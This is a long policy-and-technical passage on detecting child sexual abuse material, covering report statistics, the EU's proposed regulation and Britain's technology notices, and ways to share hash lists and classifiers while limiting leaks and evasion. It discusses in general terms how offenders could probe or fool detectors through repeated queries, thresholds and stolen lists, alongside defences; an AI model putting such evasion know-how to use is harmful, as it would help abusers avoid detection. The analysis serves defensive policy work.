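The IWF's analysts confirmed 312,030 reports in 2025, up 7% from 291,730 in 2024, according to its *EU Failure on Child Safety* (2026). But the total also depends on how much the analysts look for and how quickly they work.

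NCMEC's annual report does not give the share of files that companies found by matching known images. The closest figure is how often the same file appeared. In companies' reports for 2025, each unique image appeared 2.1 times on average and each unique video 3.6 times. But users or classifiers may have found some of the repeats, and an image that appeared only once in 2025 may have been on a list for years.

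None of these figures can show how often people evade detection, because a successful evasion never becomes a report. If offenders upload N illegal images and disguise a share e of them successfully, and the tool catches a share c of the others, the number of reports is

R = N × (1 − e) × c.

If a tool catches 90% of undisguised images, one million undisguised uploads produce 900,000 reports. Two million uploads produce the same number if half are disguised well enough to evade the tool. Someone who sees only the number of reports can't tell whether no uploads are evading detection this way or half of them are.

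An operator could estimate how many illegal images it misses by using a second method on the same uploads. If the hash list finds 800 illegal images and a classifier finds 500, with 400 found by both, the list has caught 80% of the classifier's images. This suggests that there are 800 ÷ 0.8 = 1,000 illegal images in total. The calculation assumes that the two methods miss images independently, so the estimate will be too low if images that evade one tend to evade the other. User complaints would be a more independent check in public spaces, but members of a private group that trades abuse images are unlikely to report each other.

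### Two gaps in European law

The European Union has twice withdrawn the clear legal permission that companies relied on to scan private messages. This allows a different kind of test, since the size of any large fall in reports after scanning stops would show how much scanning had been finding.

EU privacy rules began to restrict the scanning of private messages in December 2020. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* reports that reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58% and stayed down until a temporary exemption took effect in 2021. The IWF says the fall took 18 weeks. If little else changed, message scanning had produced at least that share of the reports, and possibly more if some companies kept scanning. The fall also suggests that evasion was not widespread at the time, because switching off a tool that everyone could evade would not have reduced reports. However,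 most of this period came before outsiders are known to have been able to run PhotoDNA.

The 2026 gap could have been a better test. The European Parliament voted against extending the exemption in March, the month Deryck and colleagues published their description of PhotoDNA, and the exemption lapsed on 3 April. NCMEC wrote that platforms could no longer scan voluntarily. The IWF, which also wanted the exemption back, said the law was uncertain and did not explicitly prohibit detection.

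In Google's *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety*, the largest companies, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap, announced that they would continue to take voluntary action on their messaging services. Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, reported in June that Germany's federal police, who had warned of a drastic fall in reports, were still receiving more than 500 a day from NCMEC. The number had dipped slightly, but it often fluctuated, and the police had found no specific connection with the end of the exemption.

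Meister concluded that the exemption was unnecessary. The German figures support that view for companies willing to rely on other legal grounds, such as their terms of service. They don't show that scanning is unnecessary, because the companies that provide most reports kept scanning. The IWF still cites the fall in 2020 when it argues for a permanent law, and gives no comparable figure for 2026.

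Only slightly more than half of the reports that reached the German police concerned a crime under German law. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of parliament for the Left party, called the rest false reports. Some were probably mistakes by a tool or a reviewer, but others may have been correct matches with images that are illegal in the United States but not in Germany. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of both what detection achieves and what it misses.

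The exemption returned on 31 July and will last until 3 April 2028 (Euronews, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*, 2026). The new version excludes some end-to-end encrypted messages. The law requires the European Commission to report on whether scanning is proportionate and whether better technology is reducing errors. In 2025 the Commission wrote that "available data are insufficient" to judge proportionality, according to Patrick Breyer's *Chat control evaluation report*. Breyer is a prominent opponent of message scanning, but the Commission wants scanning to continue and had no obvious reason to understate its evidence.

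### Whether offenders bother

Many people who work in child protection think most offenders take few precautions. The number of repeated images and the fall in 2020 both support this view.

Critics reply that the most dangerous offenders are also the most careful. Interviews with convicted offenders can't show whether this is true, because the police are more likely to catch people who take few precautions. We also can't assume that offenders who are more skilled with computers do more harm. In 2025 NCMEC passed on more than 53,000 reports as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger, and over 800 in which an offender had travelled to meet a child. Some very dangerous people evidently do get reported, but NCMEC found these cases partly by reading chats and other information, so they can't all be attributed to image matching.

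Both sides could be right. Suppose that 95 of every 100 offenders take no precautions, the other five evade detection completely, and each of those five does 20 times as much harm as one of the 95. A tool that catches 90% of the careless ones would catch 85.5 of the 100 offenders. But the careful five would be responsible for

(5 × 20) ÷ (5 × 20 + 95) ≈ 51%

of the harm, and the tool would reach people responsible for only 44%. The 20 is invented, and nobody has good evidence for the real figure.

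Hash lists cover only images that analysts have already catalogued, so a weakness in hash matching mainly helps people who circulate known material. Someone who photographs their own abuse of a child doesn't need to alter the new picture to get past the list. The weakness may still protect some abusers, since police sometimes find them through old images they have also shared.

Offenders also have easier ways to avoid detection than altering images. They can use an encrypted service, move to a website that doesn't scan, as the South Korean figures suggest some do, or post from a hijacked account, as criminals did in the German cases. If disguised images are rare, that may be because these options work well enough, rather than because offenders are careless or the tools are hard to fool.

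Today's behaviour would be a poor guide to what offenders would do under a law that required scanning almost everywhere. Those who now choose a different app would have more reason to disguise their images, and could do so with a program written by someone more skilled.

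## The EU's planned common database and Britain's power to require detection tools

No EU law currently requires companies to scan private messages, though the nickname "Chat Control" can suggest otherwise. Critics use it for both the temporary rules, which allow companies to scan voluntarily, and a proposed permanent law. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social network Yubo as companies that scan under the temporary rules.

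The old temporary rules had already lapsed when lawmakers revisited them this summer, so lawmakers could not legally extend them and had to write new ones, according to Tar (2026), in *Online platforms could regain EU legal basis to voluntarily detect child abuse*. The new rules run until 3 April 2028, whatever happens to the permanent law.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the permanent law in May 2022. It would set up an agency, the EU Centre, to supply online services across the EU with a common database and free detection tools. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, both have to pass the law, and they have been negotiating the text with the Commission since December 2025 in meetings called trilogues. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, describes their differences over scanning. The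 Commission had proposed making services search all their users' content. The Parliament would make them search only the content of suspects. The governments want no compulsory scanning but want to let companies go on scanning everyone voluntarily.

### Three databases

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a negotiating text dated 16 February, shows the three versions side by side and marks what the negotiators had agreed. Article 44 covers the databases, Article 46 covers who may use them, and Article 50 covers the free tools.

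| Provision | What it would do | Status in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 44(1) | Create databases for known material, new material and grooming | Undisputed, awaiting formal endorsement |
| 44(2)(a) | Fill them with hashes and other "indicators" | On hold |
| 44(2)(b) | Add lists of web addresses | Provisionally agreed |
| 44(3) | Decide which authorities can declare material illegal | On hold |
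| 46(2) | Give operators access | On hold |
| 46(4) | Give Europol and national police access | Provisionally agreed |
| 46(7) | Make the Centre check its entries regularly | Provisionally agreed |
| 46(8) | Make the Centre store the data securely | Governments still checking |
| 50(1) | Offer operators free tools from an official list | On hold |
| 50(1), third part | Consult experts before listing a tool | Provisionally agreed |
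| 50(5a) | Support free, open-source tools (Parliament's proposal) | On hold |

An indicator is a "digital identifier" that helps a service detect something. For known images, the indicator is presumably a hash, and the negotiators planned to say so in the law's introduction. It is much less clear what an indicator would be for new material, because nobody can hash a picture that no analyst has seen. The third database, on grooming (adults approaching children online for sexual purposes), has the same problem because every conversation is different.

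An indicator for new material would probably have to be a trained classifier or something derived from one, which would make the second database very different from the first. Offenders can use a stolen hash list to check which images the authorities know about, but with a stolen classifier they can test whether a picture will be flagged. Article 44 calls the contents of both databases "indicators", and Article 47 leaves the Commission to decide their precise content later.

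The risk from the lists of web addresses is easier to picture, because similar lists in Denmark, Finland and Australia all became public. Internet providers would use the Centre's list to carry out blocking orders, and the governments also want search engines to use one to remove results. A leak would therefore expose addresses from the whole EU instead of one country. The draft does deal with one fault of the older lists, by requiring the Centre to check regularly that each address still meets the legal conditions for listing and to delete it immediately if it does not. The Danish police had left live abuse sites on their blocklist for more than a year, and a duty to review entries might at least prompt someone to contact the hosting company.

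Article 44 is less clear about how the Centre would replace its hashes. If researchers broke the hash function behind the first database, the Centre would need the original images to make new hashes. The article's list of what the databases may contain does not include images. The Centre must also keep records of national authorities' submissions for as long as the matching entries exist, but the article does not make clear whether those records include the images. If they don't, the Centre would have to ask authorities in up to 27 countries to send the images again.

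Those authorities would also decide what goes on the list. The Centre could make indicators only from material that a national authority or court had identified as illegal. The Parliament wanted judges to validate these decisions, but by June it had shown some openness to the governments' approach in return for other safeguards. The requirement for an official finding of illegality is stricter than the rules for some existing lists, but a mistake would reach every service that used the database.

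### Who would get access

Only the Centre's staff and authorised auditors would have general access to the databases. Everyone else would have to apply, stating the purpose and how much access they needed, and the Centre would consider each request separately. The Commission and the Parliament would give operators access to carry out official orders, while the governments would also give it to companies that scan voluntarily.

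The Parliament has since proposed requiring companies that scan voluntarily to connect to the Centre's database and look only for known material in it, as Rudl (2026) reported in October in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*. These companies now mainly use NCMEC's list. The Parliament's rule would protect users from companies that search for whatever they like, but it would also give every service that scans in the EU the same list.

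None of the three versions of Article 46 specifies whether "access" means downloading a copy or sending queries to a server the Centre runs. This largely determines how likely a leak is. If each copy again had a 1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% if only the five companies that scan now held copies, and 87% with 200 holders.

If the Centre kept the only copy, the number of operators would matter much less, though each operator would then have an oracle to query. The February text also leaves this choice to the Commission, in the rules it would write under Article 47.

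Article 46(8) would require the Centre to use state-of-the-art safeguards for the data it stores, but it sets no such standard for an operator's copy. The closest provision is Article 46(2), which would require the Centre to make sure that operators' access doesn't endanger the security of the data. The Parliament also asked for logs of who consulted or received data and when. The Council of the EU's note of 22 June lists logging among the points agreed by then. After a leak, investigators could tell from the logs who had held the list, but not whose copy had leaked if all the copies were identical.

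By June the negotiators had provisionally agreed on almost all the rules for the Centre, according to the same note. The main exception was whether it could search public websites on its own initiative. They settled the Centre's tasks at the sixth trilogue on 29 September, and Rudl reports that it will be allowed to search publicly accessible content for both known and new material. The terms for operators' use of the database probably remain open, because they depend on the unresolved argument about scanning.

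Even a quick agreement would not produce a database soon. The governments want voluntary scanning to be lawful from the day the law enters into force, but they want Articles 44 to 50 to apply only after 48 months. If the law entered into force in mid-2027, those articles would apply from mid-2031. The Parliament wants the Centre's provisions to apply after nine months, which seems optimistic because the Centre does not exist yet.

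### Free tools and the freedom to choose others

Under Article 50, the Centre would compile a list of detection technologies and make them available for operators to install free of charge, in some cases under a licence. Microsoft distributed PhotoDNA the same way, and both arrangements appeal to small companies that can't afford to develop their own tools.

Operators would not have to use these tools. Article 10 of the Commission's proposal would let a company under a detection order use any technology that meets the law's requirements. The governments' version would drop detection orders, so this article may not survive in its original form, but the governments don't want to prescribe a tool either.

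Companies may have less freedom to choose their tools than it appears. The Commission's version of Article 10 also requires them to use the Centre's indicators, and a hash made with one function is useless to a company that runs another. A company could choose only among the hash functions for which the Centre had made hashes, so if the Centre used only one function, every company would have to use it too. A small web host would also find it hard to turn down a free tool with the database already attached in favour of one it had to pay for and connect itself.

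The Parliament proposed that the Centre support the development of detection tools and release them as free, open-source software. It also wanted the Centre to publish the names of the manufacturers whose tools it offered. Both ideas would let independent researchers look for mistakes before thousands of services depended on a tool. They would also give attackers the program without anyone leaking it. Given what happened to PhotoDNA and NeuralHash, the developers should probably assume that attackers will get a widely installed program anyway. But an open-source classifier for CSAM would give attackers much more than an open-source hash function would.

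### Who would test resistance to attack

The draft has rules on accuracy and on data security, but PhotoDNA shows that an accurate tool with a well-protected hash list can still be easy to fool. The Commission's version of Article 10 requires tools to be "sufficiently reliable" by keeping errors as low as possible, and Article 46(8) covers security. But Articles 44, 46 and 50 don't require a tool to withstand deliberate attacks. A lawyer could argue that Article 10's requirement that tools be effective covers this, since a tool that people can easily evade is not very effective, but a manufacturer could reply that its tool was effective on the images in its tests.

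Article 50 also does not require anyone to attack a tool before the Centre lists it. The Centre would have to ask for opinions from its Technology Committee, from a forum of victims and from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. They would have eight weeks to respond, or fourteen in a complicated case. The Centre could ignore their advice but would have to explain why. A Council of the EU note from June proposes that the committee's experts declare that they have no conflicts of interest, and describes their role as advisory.

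Eight weeks might be enough for a specialist team to attack a tool if the manufacturer handed over the program on the first day, but not if the committee has to negotiate for access. Article 50 doesn't oblige the manufacturer to provide it. South Korea, by contrast, requires a laboratory to test each private tool on altered videos before an operator may use it.

Article 50(3) lets the Centre carry out or encourage research, so it could commission attacks on detection tools itself. However, the negotiators provisionally agreed that it need not publish information if this would undermine its operations. That exception is reasonable for a working attack on a tool in use, but it could also let the Centre withhold a tool's failure rate, which an operator would need to know when deciding whether to install the tool.

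In the September talks, negotiators discussed a newer proposal for "search plans", in which companies would apparently describe the technology they use and how they prevent errors. A plan could include the results of an independent attack on that technology. But according to Rudl, the German government's negotiators did not know what the term meant and had rejected it beforehand.

The draft protects better against crafted false matches than against evasion. Companies would send their reports to the Centre, whose staff would assess them and withhold any that were "manifestly unfounded". The staff should easily recognise a crafted match, but an attacker could still waste the time of the one agency that serves the whole EU.

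### Known and new material

The scientists who oppose the law and the charities that support it often seem to be discussing different tools. On 1 December, nearly 600 security and privacy researchers urged the EU in an open letter to abandon indiscriminate scanning, according to Breyer's *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026). The academics who warned in 2023 of millions of errors a day had also argued that people could evade known-image matching by slightly altering a picture. The IWF took the opposite view in November 2025, writing that known-image matching works, is already in use and protects privacy, according to the summary in *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026).

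Both claims about matching can be true, because the IWF mostly sees undisguised copies. But the IWF's claim doesn't apply to the other two databases in Article 44, since finding new images or grooming requires a different kind of tool.

Vera Wilde, a researcher at the Charité hospital in Berlin, argued in Internet Policy Review in September that the law should treat matching known images and searching for new material separately. Testers can count a tool's mistakes in matching because they know which images are on the list. They have no such list for new material, because nobody has yet found the images that matter. Wilde points out that the Commission's draft sets stricter conditions for more intrusive searches but applies the same one-sentence standard of reliability to all of them. She wants a credible plan for validating tools before anyone uses them to look for new material.

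She supports this with a result from work by I. J. Good and Alan Turing on unseen species. If a biologist catches 1,000 butterflies and 50 belong to species that turn up only once, then the chance that the next butterfly is of a new species is roughly

50 ÷ 1,000 = 5%.

A biologist netting butterflies can estimate how many species are missing from the catch, but not what they look like. The estimate also assumes that butterflies don't change their behaviour to avoid the net, which isn't true of offenders trying to avoid detection.

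Wilde also reports that prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia tested classifiers on seized material and found false positive rates of 5% to 7%. At those rates, the classifiers would wrongly flag 50,000 to 70,000 of every million innocent pictures. The prosecutors had tuned these research tools to miss as little as possible, so a messaging service would not run them with the same settings. But images on a seized hard drive are also much easier to classify than ordinary people's photographs.

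Her claim that nobody can establish the accuracy of such a tool beforehand, even in principle, goes too far. A tester can train a classifier on images confirmed before a certain date and try it on ones that analysts confirmed later. After deployment, reviewers can count how many flags were right, as they did at fal with OpenAI's classifier. Her objection does hold for the illegal images the tool missed, because reviewers can't count those.

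The set of correct answers for testing tools on known images is also incomplete once people disguise those images. Testers can measure how a tool handles familiar alterations, but not ones that attackers have yet to invent. Wilde's distinction is therefore more useful for judging false alarms than for judging evasion.

Separating the tasks could also reduce the risk of leaks. A company that only wants to match known images does not need a classifier. If the law kept the two apart, fewer companies would hold the classifier, and the Centre could set stricter conditions for those that did.

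The governments disagree on what companies should be free to look for. A German diplomatic cable of 18 November records that at least nine wanted to allow searches for known images, new images and grooming. Others would leave out grooming, and some would allow only known images. The Parliament insists that searches be limited to known images and to particular users, with a judge's approval (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*).

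### Encryption and the December talks

The Commission's original plan included client-side scanning of end-to-end encrypted messages. Both lawmaking bodies have since rejected compulsory scanning of these messages. In the spring the Council of the EU (2026) expected an easy agreement on this point, and in June Meister reported that the negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted content from the law. He thought this probably ruled out client-side scanning.

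The Council's note of 22 June words the agreement differently, saying that the law does cover encrypted communications but creates no obligation to decrypt them or provide access to them. A messaging service could therefore have other duties under the law, such as assessing risks, without having to break its encryption. The lack of an obligation to scan encrypted messages doesn't stop a company from scanning them voluntarily.

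According to Reuter, a document leaked on 1 December shows that Ireland, which chairs the governments' side of the talks, has proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that companies could then scan messages on users' phones before encrypting them. The proposal has not been agreed. If it passed and a large messaging company began such scanning, every user of its app would receive a copy of the detection program, as every iPhone owner did with NeuralHash.

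EU ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a mandate for the last round of talks. Reuter reported that afternoon that there was no decision yet, and thought it far from certain that the negotiators would finish on 8 December as planned. The two sides have been stuck on the same question for months. After the September trilogue, the Irish chair noted that it had no mandate to accept the Parliament's targeted orders for private messages (Alexandersson, 2026, *Chat Control 2*). One idea now under discussion would combine voluntary scanning of everyone with broader compulsory orders. Konstantin Macher of the German campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft called this ridiculous, because the choice was supposed to be between mass surveillance and targeted measures.

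### Britain's technology notices

Britain has already passed a law granting the kind of power that the EU is still debating. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can issue a technology notice ordering a service to use accredited technology to find CSAM, whether users share it publicly or privately. For terrorist material, the power covers only public content. A notice can also order a company to do its best to develop or obtain a suitable tool.

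Before Ofcom issues a notice requiring a company to use detection tools, it must get a report from an independent expert and warn the company. It must also consider privacy, freedom of expression and whether something less intrusive would work. A notice can last for up to three years. A company that ignores one risks a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

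Accreditation means that Ofcom, or a body it appoints, has certified that a tool meets minimum standards of accuracy. Ministers approve the standards on Ofcom's advice. In December 2024 Ofcom consulted on two ways of applying them. Assessors could score only the evidence that a developer submitted about its own tool, or they could also have the tool tested independently. There were then no approved standards and no accredited tools, so Ofcom could not yet issue a notice requiring one.

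An audit of the developer's evidence would be quicker and would not require giving testers illegal images, but its value would depend on whether the developer had tested the right things. The Home Office's figures for its Islamic State classifier, for example, left out altered videos.

The Act requires standards of accuracy but does not mention resistance to attack. Ministers could still include it by defining accuracy partly through tests on deliberately altered images. Ofcom described such attacks in its 2022 paper. If the standards covered only unaltered pictures and ordinary copies, PhotoDNA might well qualify, and services under a notice would then have to run a tool that attackers can already practise evading on their own computers.

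The British system would also lead services to rely on fewer tools than the EU draft might. An EU operator could in principle use any tool that met the law's requirements, whereas a British notice has to name accredited technology or require something that meets the same standards. Few developers may be able to afford accreditation, and those who get it will have a reason not to change their tools if a change means being accredited again. A fix for a newly discovered attack could then reach operators later than the attack does.

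The government told the House of Lords in September 2023 that Ofcom could issue a technology notice to an encrypted service only where this was technically feasible. That reassured some messaging companies, but the power remained in the Act. The detection rules that Ofcom published in November 2026 have a different legal basis and apply only to content that users share publicly. Ofcom would need to issue a technology notice to make a company search private messages.

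## Ways to share detection among many operators

The EU draft does not settle whether operators would download the common database or send queries to it. Suppliers already offer both options. *Increasing Adversarial Uncertainty to Scale Private Similarity Testing* (Hua, Namavari and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of remote checking by what the customer sends: the image itself, a hash of it, or a cryptographically protected message that the supplier cannot read. The table also includes the older practice of giving every operator a copy of the database.

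| Arrangement | What the operator or phone holds | What the supplier learns about uploads | What a thief gets from one operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed copies | Program and hash list | Nothing | Both |
| Hosted, operator sends images | A login | Every image | A login that the supplier can cancel |
| Hosted, operator sends hashes | Hash program and a login | Every hash | The program and the login |
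| Cryptographic matching | Hash program, sometimes with an unreadable list | At most, which images match | The program |

Sending hashes protects users less than it seems to. Hua and colleagues point out that a supplier can identify many of the hashed pictures by comparing each hash with those of pictures it already knows.

### Hosted matching

The Dutch Hash Check Service is a simple example. Offlimits, which runs the Dutch hotline for reporting abuse images, offers it free to hosting companies. Using it is voluntary (Offlimits' *What is the Hash Check Service?*). The service checks the hash of an image or video against a central database and tells the company whether it is on a list, according to Web-IQ's *Making the Internet safer together!*, which describes an earlier version. The lists come from the Dutch and Canadian police, Interpol and NCMEC (Offlimits' *The Hash Check Service*),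 but the hosting company does not receive them. Web-IQ's *Hash Check Service* reports billions of checks a year. The Dutch government funds the service, and commercial moderation firms pay a cost-based fee.

The IWF launched Image Intercept in April 2025 with Home Office funding, as IWF's *Teens face ‘crisis’ of online sexual exploitation* (2025) announced. Larger members of the IWF can get the hash list itself, but Image Intercept's customers only send images and videos for checking. The 2025 figures in IWF's *Image Intercept* work out at one confirmed match in about 770 checks. That is more than three times Microsoft's 2015 estimate of the share of illegal uploads across the whole internet, probably because the service attracts sites with a CSAM problem. One customer, the image host Zupimages, said that the authorities had previously suspended its service over CSAM.

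Cloudflare, an American company that carries traffic for millions of websites, began offering its customers a free scanning tool in 2019. It checks images that pass through Cloudflare's network, blocks any that match known child sexual abuse material and notifies the site's owner. Paine and Graham-Cumming wrote in *Announcing the CSAM Scanning Tool, Free for All Cloudflare Customers* that offenders who knew exactly how such tools worked might be able to alter their images to evade them. Cloudflare would therefore run the software itself instead of distributing it, and would watch for attempts to abuse the service. Techdirt's *Cloudflare Makes It Easier For All Its Users* observed that secrecy normally prevents outsiders from examining the tools and small companies from getting them. Hosting gives small companies access, but outsiders still can't examine the tools.

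Hosting keeps the list out of operators' hands, but it can't make a leaked program secret again, and Image Intercept relies partly on PhotoDNA.

### Who may ask, and how often

A hosted service protects its list only if strangers can't query it freely. The IWF reviews each applicant and allows customers to use Image Intercept only to detect, block and remove known CSAM. But vetting takes effort from both the IWF and the applicant. IFTAS's *IWF Offers Fediverse a Way to Block CSAM* (2025) lists eligibility, cost and technical work among the open questions for the volunteers who run small social networks.

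Cloudflare has made its detection tool easier to access. Site owners originally had to register with NCMEC and give Cloudflare their reporting credentials. Since February 2025 they have needed only a verified email address, according to Cloudflare's *Fight CSAM More Easily Than Ever* (2025). Truong, in *A simpler path to a safer Internet*, reports that monthly adoption then rose by 1,600%. The credentials were for filing reports, not for vetting, but they showed that each customer had dealt with NCMEC. Cloudflare can learn very little from an email address about who is using the tool. The change probably did more good than harm, since paperwork had put off thousands of honest site owners, but Cloudflare now depends more on noticing misuse afterwards.

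Limiting the number of queries offers only partial protection. Image Intercept is free for up to a million checks a month, a limit that seems meant to control costs. Madden and colleagues allowed their attacks 5,000 trials per image, so a million checks would cover 200 images. The most demanding attacks by Jain and colleagues, at up to eight million trials, would take up to eight months' allowance for one image.

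The pattern of queries reveals more than their number. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed that a service keep a history of queries so that it could notice someone submitting successive versions of a picture. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, report that an attacker who sees only the final verdict often needs tens of thousands of very similar queries. Their detector finds runs of similar queries, then checks whether each query seems to depend on the answers before it. It caught up to 100% of simulated attacks on classifiers, with a false alarm rate of at most 6%.

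Even at that rate, a service that examined one run of queries from each of 10,000 honest customers could wrongly suspect 600 of them. Lee and colleagues also note that an attacker with several accounts can get around checks that look at one account at a time. The service can compare queries across all accounts instead, but then it has to keep a record of what every customer's users upload. Even if the record holds only perceptual hashes, these reveal something about the pictures, so anyone who stole it would get information about innocent people.

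### The operator's reaction

A supplier can vet operators but not the operators' users, who can learn that an image matched whenever an operator visibly responds. When Cloudflare finds a match, any visitor sees error 451, the web's code for content unavailable for legal reasons, in place of the picture. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem with lists of fraudulent websites, where a fraudster can pose as an ordinary user to find out which of their own pages are listed.

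An operator could hide whether an image matched by appearing to accept the upload, showing it to nobody and acting against the account later. This might work for private online storage, but people in a public forum would notice that the picture was missing, and leaving it visible would defeat the purpose of the tool. Operators therefore can't fully prevent people from uploading images to learn whether the tool detects them. The risk of a police report deters only people who are testing real abuse images and whom the operator can identify.

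### Secret and varied thresholds

Cloudflare's developers expected customers to want different matching thresholds. Paine and Graham-Cumming imagined a large social network and a new forum for parents both choosing loose thresholds, the network because its staff could review every flag and the forum so that it could automatically block every flagged image. They imagined a bank choosing a strict one. In their demonstration, an edited photograph of some dogs was 4,913 units from the original, while two unrelated photographs were 713,061 units apart, which leaves plenty of room for different thresholds.

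Their reasons were commercial, but varied thresholds also provide a little security, because a picture that only just evades one site may be caught by another. However, a picture that gets past the loosest threshold also gets past all the stricter ones. If an altered picture is 200 units from the listed original, every operator with a threshold below 200 will miss it. An attacker who doesn't know the thresholds can therefore aim well beyond any that an operator is likely to use. This may damage the picture more, so keeping thresholds secret has some value. Secrecy would have done little against the attacks by Deryck and colleagues, which changed the hashes a great deal without visible damage.

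### A different model for each operator

A more ambitious idea is to give each operator its own version of the detector, so that an attack on one fails on the others. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, using classifiers for road signs and for everyday animals and vehicles. They trained ten copies separately, then altered pictures to fool one copy and measured how often those pictures also fooled another.

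With one attack on the road-sign classifiers, about 7% of the altered pictures fooled separately trained copies. The researchers then tried adding a small component with a different secret setting to each copy, which requires no retraining. That reduced the figure to 0.5% and lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 95.8% to 95.3%. The method worked less well against a different attack on the animal and vehicle classifiers, where 27% of the altered pictures fooled separately trained copies and 9.2% fooled the modified ones.

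Training each copy separately took 3,800 seconds, so 200 copies would occupy one processor for about nine days. These models handled pictures only 32 pixels wide, and a detector for real photographs would take far more computing time. Starting every copy from the same public base model would save money but make attacks more likely to transfer. Attackers can also pool several copies to overcome the differences, and Zhang and colleagues found that the protection weakened as more buyers colluded.

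In *Sitatapatra*, Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019) built a secret key into each network. They trained the network so that ordinary pictures would not produce certain internal values that depended on the key, and any picture that produced them raised an alarm. This added at most 7.5% to the computation. On their largest network, the alarm caught more than 90% of the most heavily altered pictures, but about 1% or fewer of some subtler ones. Using different keys gave only partial protection. With one of the subtler attacks, pictures made to fool one network reduced the accuracy of another, with a different key, from 93.6% to about 61%.

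The researchers thought that a bank might reasonably have its own key, but that a maker of cheap cameras could manage only a few dozen families of devices, as some makers of pay-TV cards do. Suppose that a supplier divided 78 operators into six families of 13. An altered picture that worked throughout one family and on 7% of the other operators would get past about

13 + 0.07 × 65 ≈ 18

operators instead of 78. That would be a large improvement, but no supplier of CSAM detection appears to offer such copies, and neither team tested anything resembling abuse images.

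Hash functions are harder to vary than classifiers. Jain and colleagues judged that a secret variant of a hash function would probably not stop their attack, and that it would recognise ordinary copies less well, because the existing functions already use the most important features of an image. A list-keeper would also need a separate list for each version. At 100 images a second, one machine would take about 280 days to hash 12.1 million images in 200 versions. A list-keeper that held the original images could speed this up with more machines. Even then, operators could no longer exchange hashes directly.

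### Replacing the detector

Hash lists grow constantly, so Project Arachnid's *Best Practices for Reducing the Availability of CSAM on Internet Based Services* advises companies to rescan old uploads periodically. Rescanning would be just as useful after a company changes its detector. An altered picture that evaded the old tool might not evade the new one, so an offender could not rely on a stored picture remaining undetected.

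If a supplier replaced its detector every year, an attack discovered at a random time would work for six months on average. PhotoDNA, by contrast, has been in use since 2009. But replacement helps only while attackers don't have the new version. If the supplier sends a copy to every operator or phone, attackers may get one the same day. Replacement therefore makes most sense for a hosted service, which can change its detector without distributing copies.

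*Double Down on Defense* (2026) proposes a way to strengthen eight existing hash functions without retraining them. One part of the method is to change a picture imperceptibly before publication, so that later copies are harder to disguise. A photo agency could use this step for its own pictures. This step would not help with catalogued abuse images, because the unprotected originals are already circulating.

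### Tracing a leak

The EU's proposed logs would record who had received the common database, but not whose copy had leaked. A supplier could find out by marking each copy, for example by adding a few hashes of harmless, specially made images, with a different selection for each recipient. Seven such hashes, each either present or absent, give 2⁷ = 128 combinations, enough for 78 operators.

Seven would be too few if a thief published only part of the list. Suppose that a thief releases a random 1% of the entries. If the copy contains 20 entries found in no other copy, the chance that at least one appears in the release is

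1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

With 500 such entries it is more than 99%. A thief with two copies could compare them and remove whatever differed, although cryptographers have developed marking schemes that survive some such attacks.

Artificial entries could cause legal difficulties. The EU Centre, for example, could make entries only from material that a national authority had found illegal. A list-keeper could instead make tiny changes to genuine perceptual hashes. Changing one of the 144 numbers in a PhotoDNA hash by 1 changes its distance from another hash by at most 1, which has almost no effect on matching.

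No major list-keeper appears to have said publicly that it marks its copies, though one that does would have good reason to keep it secret. Marks don't prevent leaks, and they identify the source only if the stolen list is found, so they can't help trace an offender who uses a list privately.

Tracing an attack to a particular model is less reliable. Shumailov and colleagues trained a program to identify which of four keyed networks an attacker had used to make an altered picture. It was right about 72% of the time for one kind of attack, but only 40% for a mixture of three kinds, compared with 25% for guessing. A supplier might use such a result to decide which customer to investigate first, but it would not justify an accusation.

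### Cryptographic matching

Cryptographers have tried to let a service check a picture without seeing it and without revealing the blocklist. Apple's blinded matching was one attempt. *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication* (Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2021) describes others for encrypted messaging, including some that hide both the blocklist and the result from the user.

In the version for near matches that Hua and colleagues describe, the server divides its hashes into groups, and the phone retrieves the group most likely to contain a match without revealing its choice to the server. The phone and server then calculate together whether any hash in the group is close enough, without showing each other their data.

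Kulshrestha and Mayer describe their designs as practical for phones, but Hua and colleagues call the overhead prohibitive. Checking one picture against about a million hashes took 27.5 seconds, after 37.2 seconds of setup, and the system missed almost 17% of slightly changed copies. At that speed, checking the 4.5 billion images that WhatsApp users shared each day in 2017 would take about 1.4 million workstations running continuously. NCMEC's list is also about 12 times as long as the one tested.

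Hua and colleagues developed a faster method in which the phone sends the server a deliberately imprecise part of an image's hash, which narrows the search to an average of 9.3% of the database. A check against more than eight million entries took less than half a second, but only in a version that sent the shortlisted hashes to the phone. Each query would therefore give the user readable entries from the list, as well as the result. They had warnings about disinformation in mind and said the approach might not suit CSAM, where the person receiving a picture may be an offender.

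Thomas and colleagues at Google chose cryptographic hashes for their design. These make crafted false matches impractical but miss altered copies. They thought no one had yet worked out how to make a perceptual hash that would resist attack on a user's device without relying on secrecy or human review.

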